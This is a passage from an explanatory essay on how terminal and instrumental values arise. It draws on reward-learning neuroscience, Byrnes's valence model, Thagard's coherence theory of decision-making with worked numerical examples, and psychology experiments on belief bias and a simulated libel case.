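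A learner with only this signal could not learn the task, because it would start by choosing at random and then strengthen whatever it had happened to do. In the researchers' computer model, ordinary reward learning first discovers the right responses, and the value-free system then stores them and gradually takes over. Consistent with this account, silencing the rear of the striatum in mice had little effect early in training, but the effect grew once they chose correctly more than about 65% of the time. Greenstreet and colleagues add that responses stored in the corresponding part of the primate brain can last more than a hundred days without reward.

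If some human habits work this way, they aren't cases of means turning into ends. A man who turns towards his old office on a Saturday is repeating an action he no longer has a reason for. He doesn't want to be there, and his brain doesn't have to assign any value to being there.

### Wanting and liking

In Mill's example, the miser wants the money but may not enjoy having it. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that the brain produces wanting and liking through partly separate mechanisms. They measure liking in rats by facial reactions, since rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine won't seek food and can starve beside it, but they still lick their lips if someone puts sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high levels of dopamine work harder for sugar without showing more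 signs of liking it.

In 2013 Berridge and a different colleague, Mike Robinson, reported an experiment in which rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again. A cached value would have stayed negative until the rats had tasted the salt and liked it. Planning from memory would also have kept them away, because they remembered the salt only as disgusting. Their need for salt seems to have made the lever attractive directly.

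This is stronger evidence against psychological hedonism than Yudkowsky's mother and the truck. These rats had no experience from which to expect enjoyment, so it is hard to argue that they were pursuing what they expected to enjoy. But the experiment concerns salt hunger in rats, and most human wants depend much more on memory and thought. The human evidence is less direct. For example, some patients with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine.

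Berridge and Terry Robinson call the attraction that a reward, or a cue for it, can have for an animal "incentive salience". They think that addictive drugs can make this attraction very strong even as the pleasure fades. *The Addict in Us all* distinguishes this kind of desire from habits and considered goals. An addict may sincerely want to stop, habitually go to places where drugs are available, and feel a powerful desire for them once she is there. Asking which of these shows what she really wants assumes that one of them must be basic.

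### Where the first rewards come from

Temporal-difference learning takes the reward r as given. It explains how a tone comes to have value if juice is rewarding, but not why juice is rewarding. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed an answer in 2014. In their theory, the body has preferred levels of water, salt, temperature and so on, and the drive measures how far the body is from those levels. The reward of an event is how much it reduces the drive.

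Suppose the preferred level of water is 10 and an animal's level is 4. If a drink raises its level by 3, the distance falls from 6 to 3, and the reward is 3. If the level were 9, the same drink would raise it to 12, the distance would grow from 1 to 2, and the reward would be −1. The value of water therefore depends on the state of the body, as it does for real animals. Keramati and Gutkin also proved that, under their assumptions, an animal that maximises these rewards over time will keep its body as close as it can to the preferred levels.

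On this theory, the preferred levels are the best candidates for axioms, since an animal doesn't have to learn them and can derive the value of a drink from them. But an animal can't wait for a drink to reach its cells before learning from it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it estimates the effect on its body from the taste. The estimate can be wrong, which is why a sweetener without calories can be rewarding. The animal then learns to want things that taste as if they meet a need but don't.

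*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* presents a related model in which the prediction error itself depends on the animal's bodily state. The model reproduces Cone and colleagues' recordings of how dopamine responses change with that state. The link between bodily need and reward is therefore fairly well tested, at least for needs such as salt and water.

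Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield extended the idea to human goals in *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019). They argue that people compare their present state with a desired state on several scales and try to reduce the distance on each. A woman who needs $20,000 for a house deposit may care a great deal about the last $500 and much less about the next $500 after that. Such theories explain why a thing's value changes with circumstances, without assuming it has a fixed worth.

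This extension is mostly conjecture. Researchers can measure and change the salt in a rat's blood, but they usually have to infer a woman's desired savings from the behaviour the theory is supposed to explain. The extension also doesn't explain where the desired state comes from. Evolution could have set the rat's preferred level of salt, but not a savings target based on the price of a house in the woman's town. She presumably wants the deposit because she wants the house, so the $20,000 is a means even though it also works as a set point.

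### Byrnes's account of learned valence

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain to help make future AI safe, has proposed a more complete account of how innate drives could lead to abstract wants. In a series of essays on valence (2023), he divides the brain into two parts. One, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger and avoiding pain. The other, which includes the cortex and striatum, learns nearly all of its contents during a person's life.

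Byrnes suggests that the brain gives every thought a valence, a single number for how attractive the thought is. Suppose a man on a sofa thinks of going for a run. If the thought has positive valence, it stays in his mind and he gets up; if negative, another thought replaces it. Innate drives supply the original rewards. The brain learns from these, by a method like temporal-difference learning, to predict the valence of new thoughts. If running makes the man feel better, the thought of running gains valence, and so may the thought of being a runner.

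On this account, the brain has no clear boundary between a want that serves a bodily need and a moral or political ideal. Wanting to sit down because one's legs hurt and wanting justice for the oppressed are both thoughts that acquired positive valence through learning from innate drives. If the brain records both terminal and instrumental values as valence, that would explain Yudkowsky's observation that they feel much the same. People can still work out by reasoning that they want one thing for the sake of another, but that knowledge would be another thought with its own valence.

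Bodily drives alone are unlikely to explain why people care about justice, so in 2025 Byrnes described two social drives, which he calls sympathy reward and approval reward. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think that someone we care about is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval reward makes it pleasant to think that people we like or admire think well of us. Because imagined approval is enough, a person can feel proud of a plan before it has achieved anything, and even if nobody will ever hear of it. A girl who admires an honest aunt could come to find honesty attractive each time she imagines the aunt's reaction, even when honesty brings her no other benefit.

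This would let a means become something very like an end. Honesty may begin as a way to avoid punishment, but approval reward would attach value to the honest act itself. Shared drives of this kind might also help explain similarities in what people value.

Some parts of the account are much better tested than others. The hypothalamus certainly contains circuits for innate drives. Stimulating one small group of neurons there, for example, makes a well-fed mouse eat. Learning from prediction errors is also well established. But a single valence for every kind of thought requires something like a common currency, and the evidence for one in the orbitofrontal cortex comes mainly from animals choosing between foods and drinks. The proposed circuits for sympathy and approval are hypotheses that Byrnes based on scattered findings rather than on experiments designed to test them. To test approval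 reward, researchers would have to find cells that respond when an animal or person thinks of being admired, then show that activating those cells makes whatever the subject was doing more attractive to it.

### Training is not deduction

Innate rewards resemble axioms in that the chain of reasons ends with them. Hume's man who hates pain has no further reason for hating it, and evolution explains why he hates it without giving him one. But a reward causes the wants it produces and does not logically imply them, as an axiom implies a theorem.

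Learned wants can depend on the order of events, whereas a theorem follows from its axioms whatever order a mathematician works in. Suppose one restaurant serves a meal worth 1 on 80% of visits and a meal worth 0 on the rest, while another always serves one worth 0.6. A diner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each, goes to whichever has the higher estimate, and learns at a rate of 0.2. If his first meal at the first restaurant is bad, his estimate of it falls to 0.4. He then tries the second, where his estimate rises towards 0.6, and he never goes back. If his first four meals at the first restaurant are good, his estimate of it reaches 0.80, and one bad meal lowers it only to 0.64, so he stays. Two diners with the same innate tastes can end up preferring different restaurants. Only the preference for the first follows from their tastes and the facts, since its meals are worth 0.8 on average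 and the other's are worth 0.6. Occasional visits to the other restaurant would correct the mistake, but people can't easily sample another career or another childhood.

People also don't always want what would reward them. Someone who has never taken heroin may avoid it because she believes it would be intensely rewarding. If reward were an axiom she derived her wants from, she would want the heroin. Instead, reward changes what people want once they receive it, and she would rather keep the wants she has.

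Wants can outlast the rewards that produced them, but the learning rules don't imply that they last forever. A cached value falls each time the expected reward fails to come. If money stopped buying anything, a miser who had only a cached value for it would slowly lose interest as he kept trying to spend it. His want could survive if he never tried to spend the money, or if something else, such as pride in being rich, kept rewarding him for having it. There is good evidence that wants outlast their original purpose in rats with long training, but the evidence is weaker for people, who in most laboratory tests soon stop working for what they no longer want. They can stop because their brains keep some record of what leads to what. People therefore do separate ends from means when they plan, although the value they attach to a means can still come from earlier learning.

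## Choosing goals and actions by coherence

Expected utility theory uses a person's goals to rank actions, without changing those goals. In the network Goetz describes, conflicting wants shift until they conflict less, so a decision could also change what the person wants. Goetz gave no rule for how the wants shift. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997), by the philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt, had already given a precise rule that covers both beliefs and wants.

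### A definition of coherence

The definition starts with a set of elements, which can be beliefs, goals, actions or anything else a person can accept or reject. Some pairs of elements fit together, such as a theory and a fact it explains, and are linked by a positive constraint. Others conflict, such as two rival theories, and are linked by a negative constraint. Each constraint has a numerical weight for its strength.

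The person divides the elements into an accepted set and a rejected set. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements in the same set, and a negative constraint if it puts them in different sets. Its coherence is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies:

W = Σ w(i, j), summed over every satisfied constraint between elements i and j

The most coherent division is the one with the largest W. It need not satisfy every constraint, since that is often impossible.

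Suppose a detective finds mud on the carpet and a key missing. The butler's guilt would explain both facts, while the gardener's would explain only the mud. Three positive constraints link the theories to the facts they explain, and a negative constraint links the two theories. If each constraint has a weight of 1, the detective can satisfy three of the four by blaming the butler and accepting both facts. But he can also satisfy three by blaming the gardener, accepting the mud and denying that the key is missing, because rejecting both the butler's guilt and the missing key satisfies the positive constraint between them.

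Thagard fixes this by giving observations some weight of their own. If each observed fact the detective accepts adds 1 to a theory's score, blaming the butler scores 5 and blaming the gardener scores 4. Blaming both also scores 5, so if only one can be guilty, the constraint between the two theories must weigh more than 1.

### Six principles for decisions

In *Deliberative coherence*, Millgram and Thagard (1996) applied this idea to decisions and argued that the right plan is often the more coherent one. The elements in their theory are actions and goals, with no sharp line between them. For someone travelling from Waterloo to Princeton, getting to Toronto airport is both a goal and an action. Six principles govern how the elements fit together.

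1. Symmetry: if one element coheres with another, the second coheres with the first.
2. Facilitation: actions that together help to achieve a goal cohere with the goal and with one another, but less strongly if the goal requires many actions.
3. Incompatibility: two elements that can't both be achieved are strongly incoherent, and two that are hard to achieve together are weakly incoherent.
4. Goal priority: some goals are desirable for reasons other than coherence.
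5. Judgment: how well an action fits a goal can depend on which factual beliefs are acceptable.
6. Decision: people choose by assessing the overall coherence of a set of actions and goals.

Symmetry is the clearest departure from the axioms-plus-consequences picture. In Yudkowsky's example, wanting chocolate gives a person a reason to want the car keys, but not the reverse. Under the symmetry principle, an action can also support a goal. For example, someone may decide to run a marathon because they already run every day.

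Giving some goals priority brings back some of the missing direction. The theory calls these goals intrinsic, and they correspond roughly to terminal values. Their priority may come from biological needs, indoctrination or comparison with other people. A person can still downgrade an intrinsic goal or even reject it. An ascetic may need food and sex as much as anyone, but let spiritual goals reduce the influence of those needs on his actions.

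A computer program called DECO turns these principles into a network. Each action or goal is a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. Those that cohere have an excitatory link, which tends to activate them together. Incompatible ones have an inhibitory link, through which each suppresses the other. A special unit that is always active has excitatory links to the intrinsic goals. The other units start at 0 and adjust together until they stop changing. The person accepts the actions and goals whose final activation is above 0 and rejects those below 0.

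### Should Howard move?

The theory's standard example comes from a joke about Howard, an expert on decision theory who has an offer from Harvard and doesn't know whether to take it. A philosopher suggests that he work out which choice maximises his expected utility, and Howard replies, "Come on. This is serious."

In the simulation, Howard can move or stay. He has three intrinsic goals: scientific understanding, his family's happiness and his own happiness. Six other goals matter because of what they lead to. The table shows which elements help achieve which goals.

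| Element | Goals it helps to achieve |
|---|---|
| Moving | Prestige, salary, excitement, intellectual environment |
| Staying | His own comfort, his family's comfort |
| Intellectual environment | Scientific understanding |
| Scientific understanding | Prestige, excitement |
| Prestige | His own happiness |
| Salary | His own happiness |
| Excitement | His own happiness |
| His own comfort | His own happiness |
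| His family's comfort | His family's happiness |
| His own happiness | His family's happiness |
| His family's happiness | His own happiness |

These make 16 positive constraints, counting the mutual support between the two kinds of happiness as two. Each has a weight of 1, and so does the priority of each of the three intrinsic goals. The incompatibility between moving and staying has a weight of 1, and the one between excitement and his own comfort has a weight of 0.5. The weights total 16 + 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 20.5.

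One can apply Thagard and Verbeurgt's definition to this network by adding up the satisfied weights.

| What Howard accepts | Satisfied weight | Constraints he fails to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, and every goal except his own comfort | 18.5 | Own comfort with own happiness; staying with family's comfort |
| Staying, and every goal | 16 | Moving with its four goals; excitement against comfort |
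| Staying, salary, and both kinds of comfort and happiness | 16.5 | Priority of scientific understanding; prestige and excitement with own happiness; moving with salary |
| Both moving and staying, and every goal | 19 | Moving against staying; excitement against comfort |

Doing both actions scores highest, but is impossible. The definition must therefore rule out accepting both, or at least give the constraint between them a weight above 1.5. If accepting both is ruled out, Howard should move and give up his own comfort. He can keep or drop his family's comfort as a goal, because the score is 18.5 either way.

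If Howard stays, he does slightly better by giving up scientific understanding, prestige, excitement and an intellectual environment than by keeping all his goals. Once he has rejected moving, rejecting the goals it would have served satisfies the constraints between moving and those goals. One of these goals is intrinsic, but its priority of 1 is too low to make it worth keeping. If that priority were above 1.5, Howard would do best to keep the goal if he stayed.

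### When the network and the count disagree

DECO doesn't add up satisfied weights. Each unit repeatedly updates its activation using the activations of its neighbours:

net input = Σ (strength of link × neighbour's activation)

new activation = 0.95 × old activation + net input × (1 − old activation)

The second formula applies when the net input is positive. A similar one lowers the activation when the net input is negative. The factor 0.95 makes activation fade slowly when there is no net input.

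Suppose each excitatory link has a strength of 0.1. On the first step, the special unit raises Howard's three intrinsic goals to 0.1. On the second, prestige and excitement rise to 0.02, because two active goals support each of them, and the other four goals rise to 0.01. On the third, moving receives 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 0.006, while staying receives 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.002. Moving leads early, and in the reported simulation the network ends up accepting moving and rejecting staying, which agrees with the count in this case.

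The count and the network disagree if comfort for Howard and his family also becomes intrinsic. This adds two priorities of 1, raising the total weight to 22.5. The best division with moving satisfies 20 of that weight and the best with staying satisfies 18.5, so moving still has the higher count. But in the reported simulation the network now selects staying.

Moving has the higher count however much priority comfort has. Howard can satisfy that priority by accepting comfort as a goal, even if he chooses an action that doesn't make him comfortable. The only constraints this leaves unsatisfied are those between staying and comfort, and the one between comfort and excitement. In the network, comfort becomes active on the first step instead of the second, so staying reaches 0.02 on the second step, while moving is still at 0. If the inhibitory link between the actions is strong enough, this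 lead can allow staying to suppress moving, which may be why the simulation came out as it did.

If every activation were exactly 1 or −1, the network's total "harmony" would equal the satisfied weight minus the unsatisfied weight, and would rank divisions just as W does. But real activations take values in between, and a network can settle on a division that isn't the best. The count could serve as an as-if model and the network as a process model, but when they yield different actions, evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A prediction about Howard therefore depends on which calculation one uses and, if it is the network, on details such as the strength of its inhibitory links.

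### Fixed goals and adjustable goals

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, someone is instrumentally rational to the extent that she adopts suitable means to her ends. The "Humean" thesis, as the entry calls it, is that this is the only kind of practical rationality. Expected utility theory fits this thesis because it takes a person's utilities as given.

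Under both theories, a person should maximise a number, but the numbers measure different things. Expected utility scores what may happen to Howard if he takes an action. W scores a whole package of actions and goals, including how well the goals suit the actions. Suppose Howard stays because moving would be too hard on his family. In an expected utility calculation, the lost excitement still counts as a loss, and he would gladly take the excitement if he could have it without moving. In the most coherent package that includes staying, he no longer wants excitement. He resembles the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Experiments would be needed to find out whether people adjust their preferences in this way.

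A new goal can also reconcile old ones. Suppose an academic cares about teaching and research, with a priority of 1 each, but finds them hard to combine, with an incompatibility of 0.5. Keeping both satisfies 2 of the 2.5 units of weight, or 80%. She then decides to write a book based on her course. Writing it helps her research and her teaching, and teaching the course helps her write it, which adds three constraints of weight 1. She now satisfies 5 of 5.5 units, or 91%, though the old conflict remains. An adviser who worked only from her existing goals could also recommend the book as a means to them. In the coherence theory, the book can also become a goal itself, because it connects the others. DECO doesn't explain how she comes up with the idea for the book.

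Expected utility theory has the advantage of separating values from beliefs, so it can distinguish a job that would probably bring Howard a little excitement from one with a small chance of bringing a great deal. DECO represents each case with a single number for how far moving facilitates excitement. The network therefore gives no clear guidance about gambles, which is where the evidence against expected utility is strongest. The published account mentions rough simulations of intransitive preferences but doesn't show that DECO can reproduce the violations of expected utility found in experiments.

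In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman denies that probability theory and decision theory describe the process of reasoning at all. He thinks there is evidence that people reason by satisfying many constraints in parallel. Even if he is right, only quite detailed evidence would support DECO's particular way of satisfying those constraints.

### Too many ways to divide the elements

Howard's 11 elements allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 divisions, which a computer can check almost instantly. With 100 elements there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ divisions, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

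Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the problem is NP-hard. If a method cleverer than checking every division always gave the right answer in a reasonable time, it could also be used to solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no such method. The difficulty comes from the negative constraints. If all the constraints were positive, accepting everything would satisfy them.

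Thagard and Verbeurgt reply that approximate methods work well. Their networks for comparing scientific theories, some with more than 150 propositions, always settled in fewer than 200 rounds of updating. Another method guarantees at least 87.8% of the greatest possible coherence. On the examples they tried, it gave the same results as the network, except in how it broke ties.

A division can be nearly as coherent as the best one but very different in content. The best division in which Howard stays satisfies 16.5 units of weight, 89% of the 18.5 for moving, so a method could meet the guarantee and still select it. The two divisions differ on 7 of his 11 elements if both keep his family's comfort as a goal. The textbook chapter *Coherence* (Blokpoel and van Rooij, 2025) explains that a nearly optimal division can differ from the best one to any extent, and that no efficient method can keep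 the number of differences below a fixed limit in every case.

A person could also get stuck in a worse division. Suppose Howard has settled into the best division with staying, and considers changing his mind about one element at a time. Accepting excitement would lower his score by 1.5, because he has rejected both moving and scientific understanding, which support excitement. Accepting scientific understanding would lower it by 2. No single change raises the score, so he never reaches the better division with moving. This gives a precise meaning to Goetz's claim that a network of wants can settle into several configurations.

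Van Rooij and Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, object that an approximate method can't explain how people maximise coherence. If the method sometimes gives an answer that isn't the most coherent one, people who follow it aren't maximising coherence in those cases. A defender has to either give up the claim that people maximise coherence or explain what about real problems lets people solve them exactly.

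The first option seems better because it doesn't require people to always find the best plan. On that view, people settle on a fairly coherent plan by some process, which the theory has to specify. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that people with limited attention and memory may consider elements one at a time, so the order would matter. A detective who thought of the gardener first might blame him and then dismiss the missing key.

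### Circles and fantasies

Someone might want to survive, look for a job so she can buy food, and then enjoy the job so much that she wants to survive to keep doing it. This circle is a problem for the axioms-plus-consequences model, because each goal gets its value only from the next.

Like most coherentists about belief, Thagard and Verbeurgt reply that support is mutual rather than running along a chain. In their network, the value of each element depends on the others at the same time. This is a good answer to the worry that mutual support can't produce a definite result, but it doesn't show that the result deserves acceptance, which is the concern behind the regress of reasons.

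Suppose the only elements are survival, food and the job, with a positive constraint between each pair. Under this definition, accepting all three satisfies every constraint, but so does rejecting all three. Giving up on life is therefore as coherent as living unless some goal has priority.

In a network without any priorities, every division has a mirror image that swaps the accepted and rejected elements and satisfies the same constraints. In Blokpoel and van Rooij's example, a person who reversed all their beliefs, and so now believed that the Moon is made of cheese and that Amsterdam isn't the capital of the Netherlands, would lose no coherence. Van Rooij and Wright think it absurd that such a person would be as justified in their beliefs as before.

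Priority breaks the tie between Howard's best division with moving, which scores 18.5, and its mirror image. The mirror image accepts staying and his own comfort and rejects everything else, including his own happiness and his family's comfort. It satisfies the same 15.5 units of weight from the other constraints but loses the three priorities, so it scores 3 less.

Thagard and Verbeurgt distinguish three versions of the theory. In pure coherence, no element has priority. In foundational coherence, some elements are certain to be accepted. In discriminating coherence, some elements have an advantage but can still lose. Their computer models all use discriminating coherence. For beliefs, the favoured elements are observations. In Blokpoel and van Rooij's example, seeing the prime minister arrive at parliament by bicycle gives you a reason to believe that he cycles to work. But you may change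 your mind if you learn that he lives in another city and that a camera crew is waiting for him each time.

This makes the theory a mixture of the two pictures, as foundherentism is for beliefs. Some goals have value that doesn't come from other goals, and actions get much of their value from these intrinsic goals. But any goal can be revised, and actions can affect which goals a person keeps. The theory is pure coherentism if intrinsic goals have no priority, and it gets closer to the axiom picture as their priority increases. If their priority were unlimited, they would be fixed like axioms, though the goals that serve them could still change. A doctoral dissertation, *Belief-Desire Coherence*, combines the two pictures in a similar way, treating "default" thoughts that come with a creature's basic design as the foundation.

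Priority is a better defence for beliefs than for goals, because observation provides an outside check on beliefs, and Goetz doubts that ultimate values have one. Intrinsic goals may come from indoctrination, and then giving them priority only protects what someone else taught the person to want. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that the problem of connecting coherence to anything outside it is "even more serious" for ethics. Their definition also relates elements only in pairs, so it can't directly represent the limit on a family that could afford any two of a bigger house, a private school and a year abroad, but not all three.

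### Who chooses the weights?

The simulation gives every form of help a weight of 1 because nobody knows how much each job would contribute to Howard's goals. The theory's defenders think the pattern of connections matters more than the weights, since people rarely know the weights. But in this example, different weights can change the decision. If moving's four positive constraints weighed 0.3 each instead of 1, the best division with moving would satisfy 15.7 units and the best with staying 16.0, so Howard should stay.

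The list of elements also affects the result. Suppose one replaces "comfort for the family" with four goals: a familiar house, a good school, nearby friends and a garden. Staying helps with each one, and each contributes to the family's happiness. The three extra goals add 6 units to the score for staying but only 3 to the score for moving. Staying now scores higher, by 22.5 to 21.5, although Howard's life and wishes haven't changed.

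Guarini (2003), in *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning*, raises both problems for Thagard's theory of ethics. Suppose that Jack broke a promise, that breaking it didn't maximise happiness, and that an action is right only if it maximises happiness. Then Jack did wrong. One could add the principle that breaking a promise is right only if it maximises happiness. Together with the facts, this principle gives the same verdict. It is a special case of the first principle, but it creates more positive constraints and so seems to strengthen the verdict. Guarini objects that the original argument already gave the verdict as much logical support as it could have. To avoid counting the same support twice, the theory would need a rule for when two principles count as one.

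Thagard's ethical theory combines four kinds of coherence. Principles must fit particular judgments, factual claims must fit the evidence, actions must fit goals, and judgments about one case must fit judgments about similar cases. He applies the theory to Paul Bernardo, a Canadian murderer who some opponents of capital punishment felt should be executed. These opponents have to weigh that feeling against considerations such as a principle about killing defenceless people and evidence about deterrence.

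Guarini points out that Thagard has no method for deciding how much each kind should count, only the hope that discussion will produce agreement. Agreement about past cases wouldn't settle the weights either. Suppose one judge gives principles a weight of 3 and similar cases a weight of 2, and another does the reverse. They will agree whenever principles and similar cases favour the same verdict, and may not discover their difference until the two conflict.

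A psychologist can partly answer this objection by measuring the weights instead of choosing them. She could ask people how strongly each goal supports another, build the network from their answers, and only then predict their decisions. If she adjusts the weights after seeing the decisions, a good fit is much weaker evidence for the model. Measuring weights can't solve Guarini's problem for ethics, because knowing how much a person cares about similar cases doesn't show how much they should.

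Guarini's last objection is that people can't work out the overall coherence of two large sets of beliefs in their heads, so they can't argue for one set by saying it is more coherent. Yet Thagard wants his theory both to describe how people reason at their best and to help them improve. Harman's view that reasoning is mostly unconscious, though people may be aware of its results, helps with the first aim. People could settle a conflict among goals without knowing the coherence score, just as they recognise a face without knowing how. Harman's view doesn't help with the second aim, because someone who wants to persuade Howard to move has to give him reasons he can consider. They could mention his family or the intellectual environment, but those are only a few of the connections that the network would use.

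## Evidence that people adjust beliefs and preferences to fit together

Logic alone can't settle what a person should believe. Suppose a woman believes that a bakery's lights are on whenever it is open, and that it is open now. These beliefs imply that the lights are on. But if she sees that they are off, she should give up one of her beliefs instead of accepting the conclusion. Harman argues from cases like this that the rules of logic concern what follows from what, not how a person should change their mind. He adds that any set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences, so a sensible person won't try to derive them all.

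The woman reasons backwards, from a false conclusion to doubts about a premise. The axioms-plus-consequences picture allows this if the belief she drops isn't a basic one. On the coherentist picture, merely favouring a conclusion can also change what a person thinks of the reasons for it.

### Believable conclusions

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students whether conclusions followed from short arguments, most of them set in passages about everyday topics. The premises of one argument were that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people doubt. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. That conclusion is true, but the premises could hold even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.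 The table shows how often people accepted each kind of conclusion.

| Experiment | People | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

People accepted valid conclusions more often than invalid ones, especially when they disbelieved the conclusion. But in every experiment they accepted believable invalid conclusions more often than unbelievable valid ones. The bias remained in the third experiment, even though the instructions stressed that people should answer yes if and only if the conclusion followed. *Debiasing by instruction* also reports an experiment in which similar instructions failed to remove the bias.

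In the second experiment, 48 of the students explained their answers. Of the 29 who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with 1 of the 19 who rejected it. Some of these explanations may be rationalisations. In the third experiment, each student judged two such problems, and those who accepted one conclusion were hardly more likely to accept the other. The same person therefore seems to rely sometimes on logic and sometimes on belief.

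Psychologists disagree about how believing a conclusion affects the way people judge an argument for it. In the first experiment, students accepted valid conclusions 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when they disbelieved the conclusions, but accepted both equally often when they believed them. Many researchers inferred that people reason less carefully about an argument when they believe its conclusion. In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that people may reason equally well in both cases, but need less convincing to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion.

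Suppose each argument gives a person an impression of its strength. The impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for valid arguments and 0 for invalid ones. If the person accepts unbelievable conclusions only when the impression is above 1, they accept 50% of the valid arguments and 16% of the invalid ones. If they accept believable conclusions whenever the impression is above −0.5, they accept 93% of the valid arguments and 69% of the invalid ones. The gap between valid and invalid arguments shrinks from 34 percentage points to 24, although the person is just as good at telling them apart.

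Most of the later evidence favours this explanation. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 people and found that believability did not generally affect how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, though its effect seemed to depend on how well a person reasoned. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) also found that believability changed the standard people applied but not their ability.

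Belief bias also depends on the type of task. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014) showed people two arguments together and asked which was valid. They found no belief bias in their first two experiments. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability affected accuracy on complex arguments but not on simple ones.

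Whichever explanation is right, belief bias is only weak evidence for the coherentist picture. Evans and colleagues told people to assume the premises were true and didn't measure whether anyone came to doubt them. A person with fixed basic beliefs could also show this bias by applying a lower standard to arguments for what they already believe.

### A libel case

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested whether people change their opinion of the premises. In their first experiment, 54 students acted as judges in an invented lawsuit. An investor called Jack Smith had posted a gloomy message about a software company, Quest, on an electronic bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, the company went bankrupt, and it sued him for libel. The two sides disagreed about six points:

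- whether the message was true
- whether the message or bad management caused the bankruptcy
- whether Smith was vindictive or wanted to protect other investors
- whether he broke a company rule about warning the management first
- whether the law should regulate speech on the internet
- whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which is not.

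The students rated statements about these issues from −5 to 5 before they heard about the case and again after reaching a verdict. Excluding six students who changed sides along the way, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, and three-quarters had high confidence in their verdict. On a scale where positive numbers favour Quest, the average rating of Quest's eventual supporters rose from 0.37 to 1.42, while that of Smith's supporters fell from −0.20 to −1.56. The gap between the groups grew from about 0.6 points to 3.0.

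Opinions on different points also came to fit together. At first, only 2 of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict were significantly positive, but afterwards 20 were.

Some of these shifts may not be changes of mind. The early questions about motive and similar matters concerned other people and companies, so a student could answer differently about Smith without changing any opinion. The answers comparing the internet to newspapers and telephones are better evidence, because the early and late questions both asked about the internet itself. At first, students found both comparisons mildly plausible, whichever side they later took. By the end, Quest's supporters accepted the newspaper comparison and rejected the telephone one, while Smith's supporters did the opposite.

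Holyoak and Simon also tested whether the shift came before the verdict. They told 30 of the students to wait for a ruling in a related case before deciding. While waiting, the students reported which side they leaned towards and rated the points again. They then learned that the ruling would not come. Among the 24 who didn't change sides, nearly all of the shift had happened by the time of the middle ratings. However, these students had already stated a leaning, so they may have been defending it.

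In a smaller experiment with 19 students, the ratings still moved towards the verdict even though a week passed between the first ratings and the case. Simon, Snow and Read (2004) report in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* that people who changed their preferred decision in another legal case also changed their view of the facts to match.

### Changing one fact

Holyoak and Simon's third experiment gave 64 students one of two accounts of Smith's past. Half read that he had a history of constructively criticising companies he invested in, and half read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. In the first group, 28% decided in favour of Quest, compared with 78% in the second.

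The new information also affected points other than his motive. The two groups started with nearly the same average on these points, but ended at −0.71 for the honest Smith and 0.93 for the dishonest one. On individual points, the difference was significant for whether the message was true, whether it caused the bankruptcy and whether Smith broke the rule, but not for internet regulation or the newspaper comparison.

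Someone who never revised a premise could produce much of this pattern, because a man's record is evidence about what he did. Suppose a student thinks that a dishonest investor would break the company's rule 60% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time. If she thinks Smith is equally likely to be either, she puts the chance that he broke the rule at 40%. If his record makes her 90% sure that he is dishonest, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 56%. His record is not evidence about whether the internet resembles a newspaper, and the experiment found no clear effect on that question.

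Holyoak and Simon tested this explanation by comparing statistical models. In their model, Smith's record directly affected only opinions of his motive, and affected the other points through the verdict. This model fitted the data better than three models in which his record directly affected his credibility on several points. But it still failed a statistical test of fit until they added a link between the truth of the message and the cause of the bankruptcy, and they did not add this link to the rival models.

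The students then judged a second case, about bonuses at an internet company. One side compared the company to a newspaper and the other to a telephone company. Students who had read about the dishonest Smith gave slightly more support to the newspaper side on whether employees or new computers deserved the credit for the company's profits. Smith's credibility can't explain this, since he had nothing to do with the second case. However, the verdicts did not differ significantly.

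When the students tried to recall their first ratings, they remembered them as closer to their final ones than they had been. Smith's supporters had averaged −0.34 on the points other than motive, but recalled ratings that averaged −0.81. Quest's supporters had averaged −0.10 and recalled 0.16. A student who remembers always holding these opinions may think she derived her verdict from them, although they changed as she decided. This fits Goetz's suggestion that people feel they are following an underlying principle when they are really judging one part of a network by the rest.

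### Choosing between job offers

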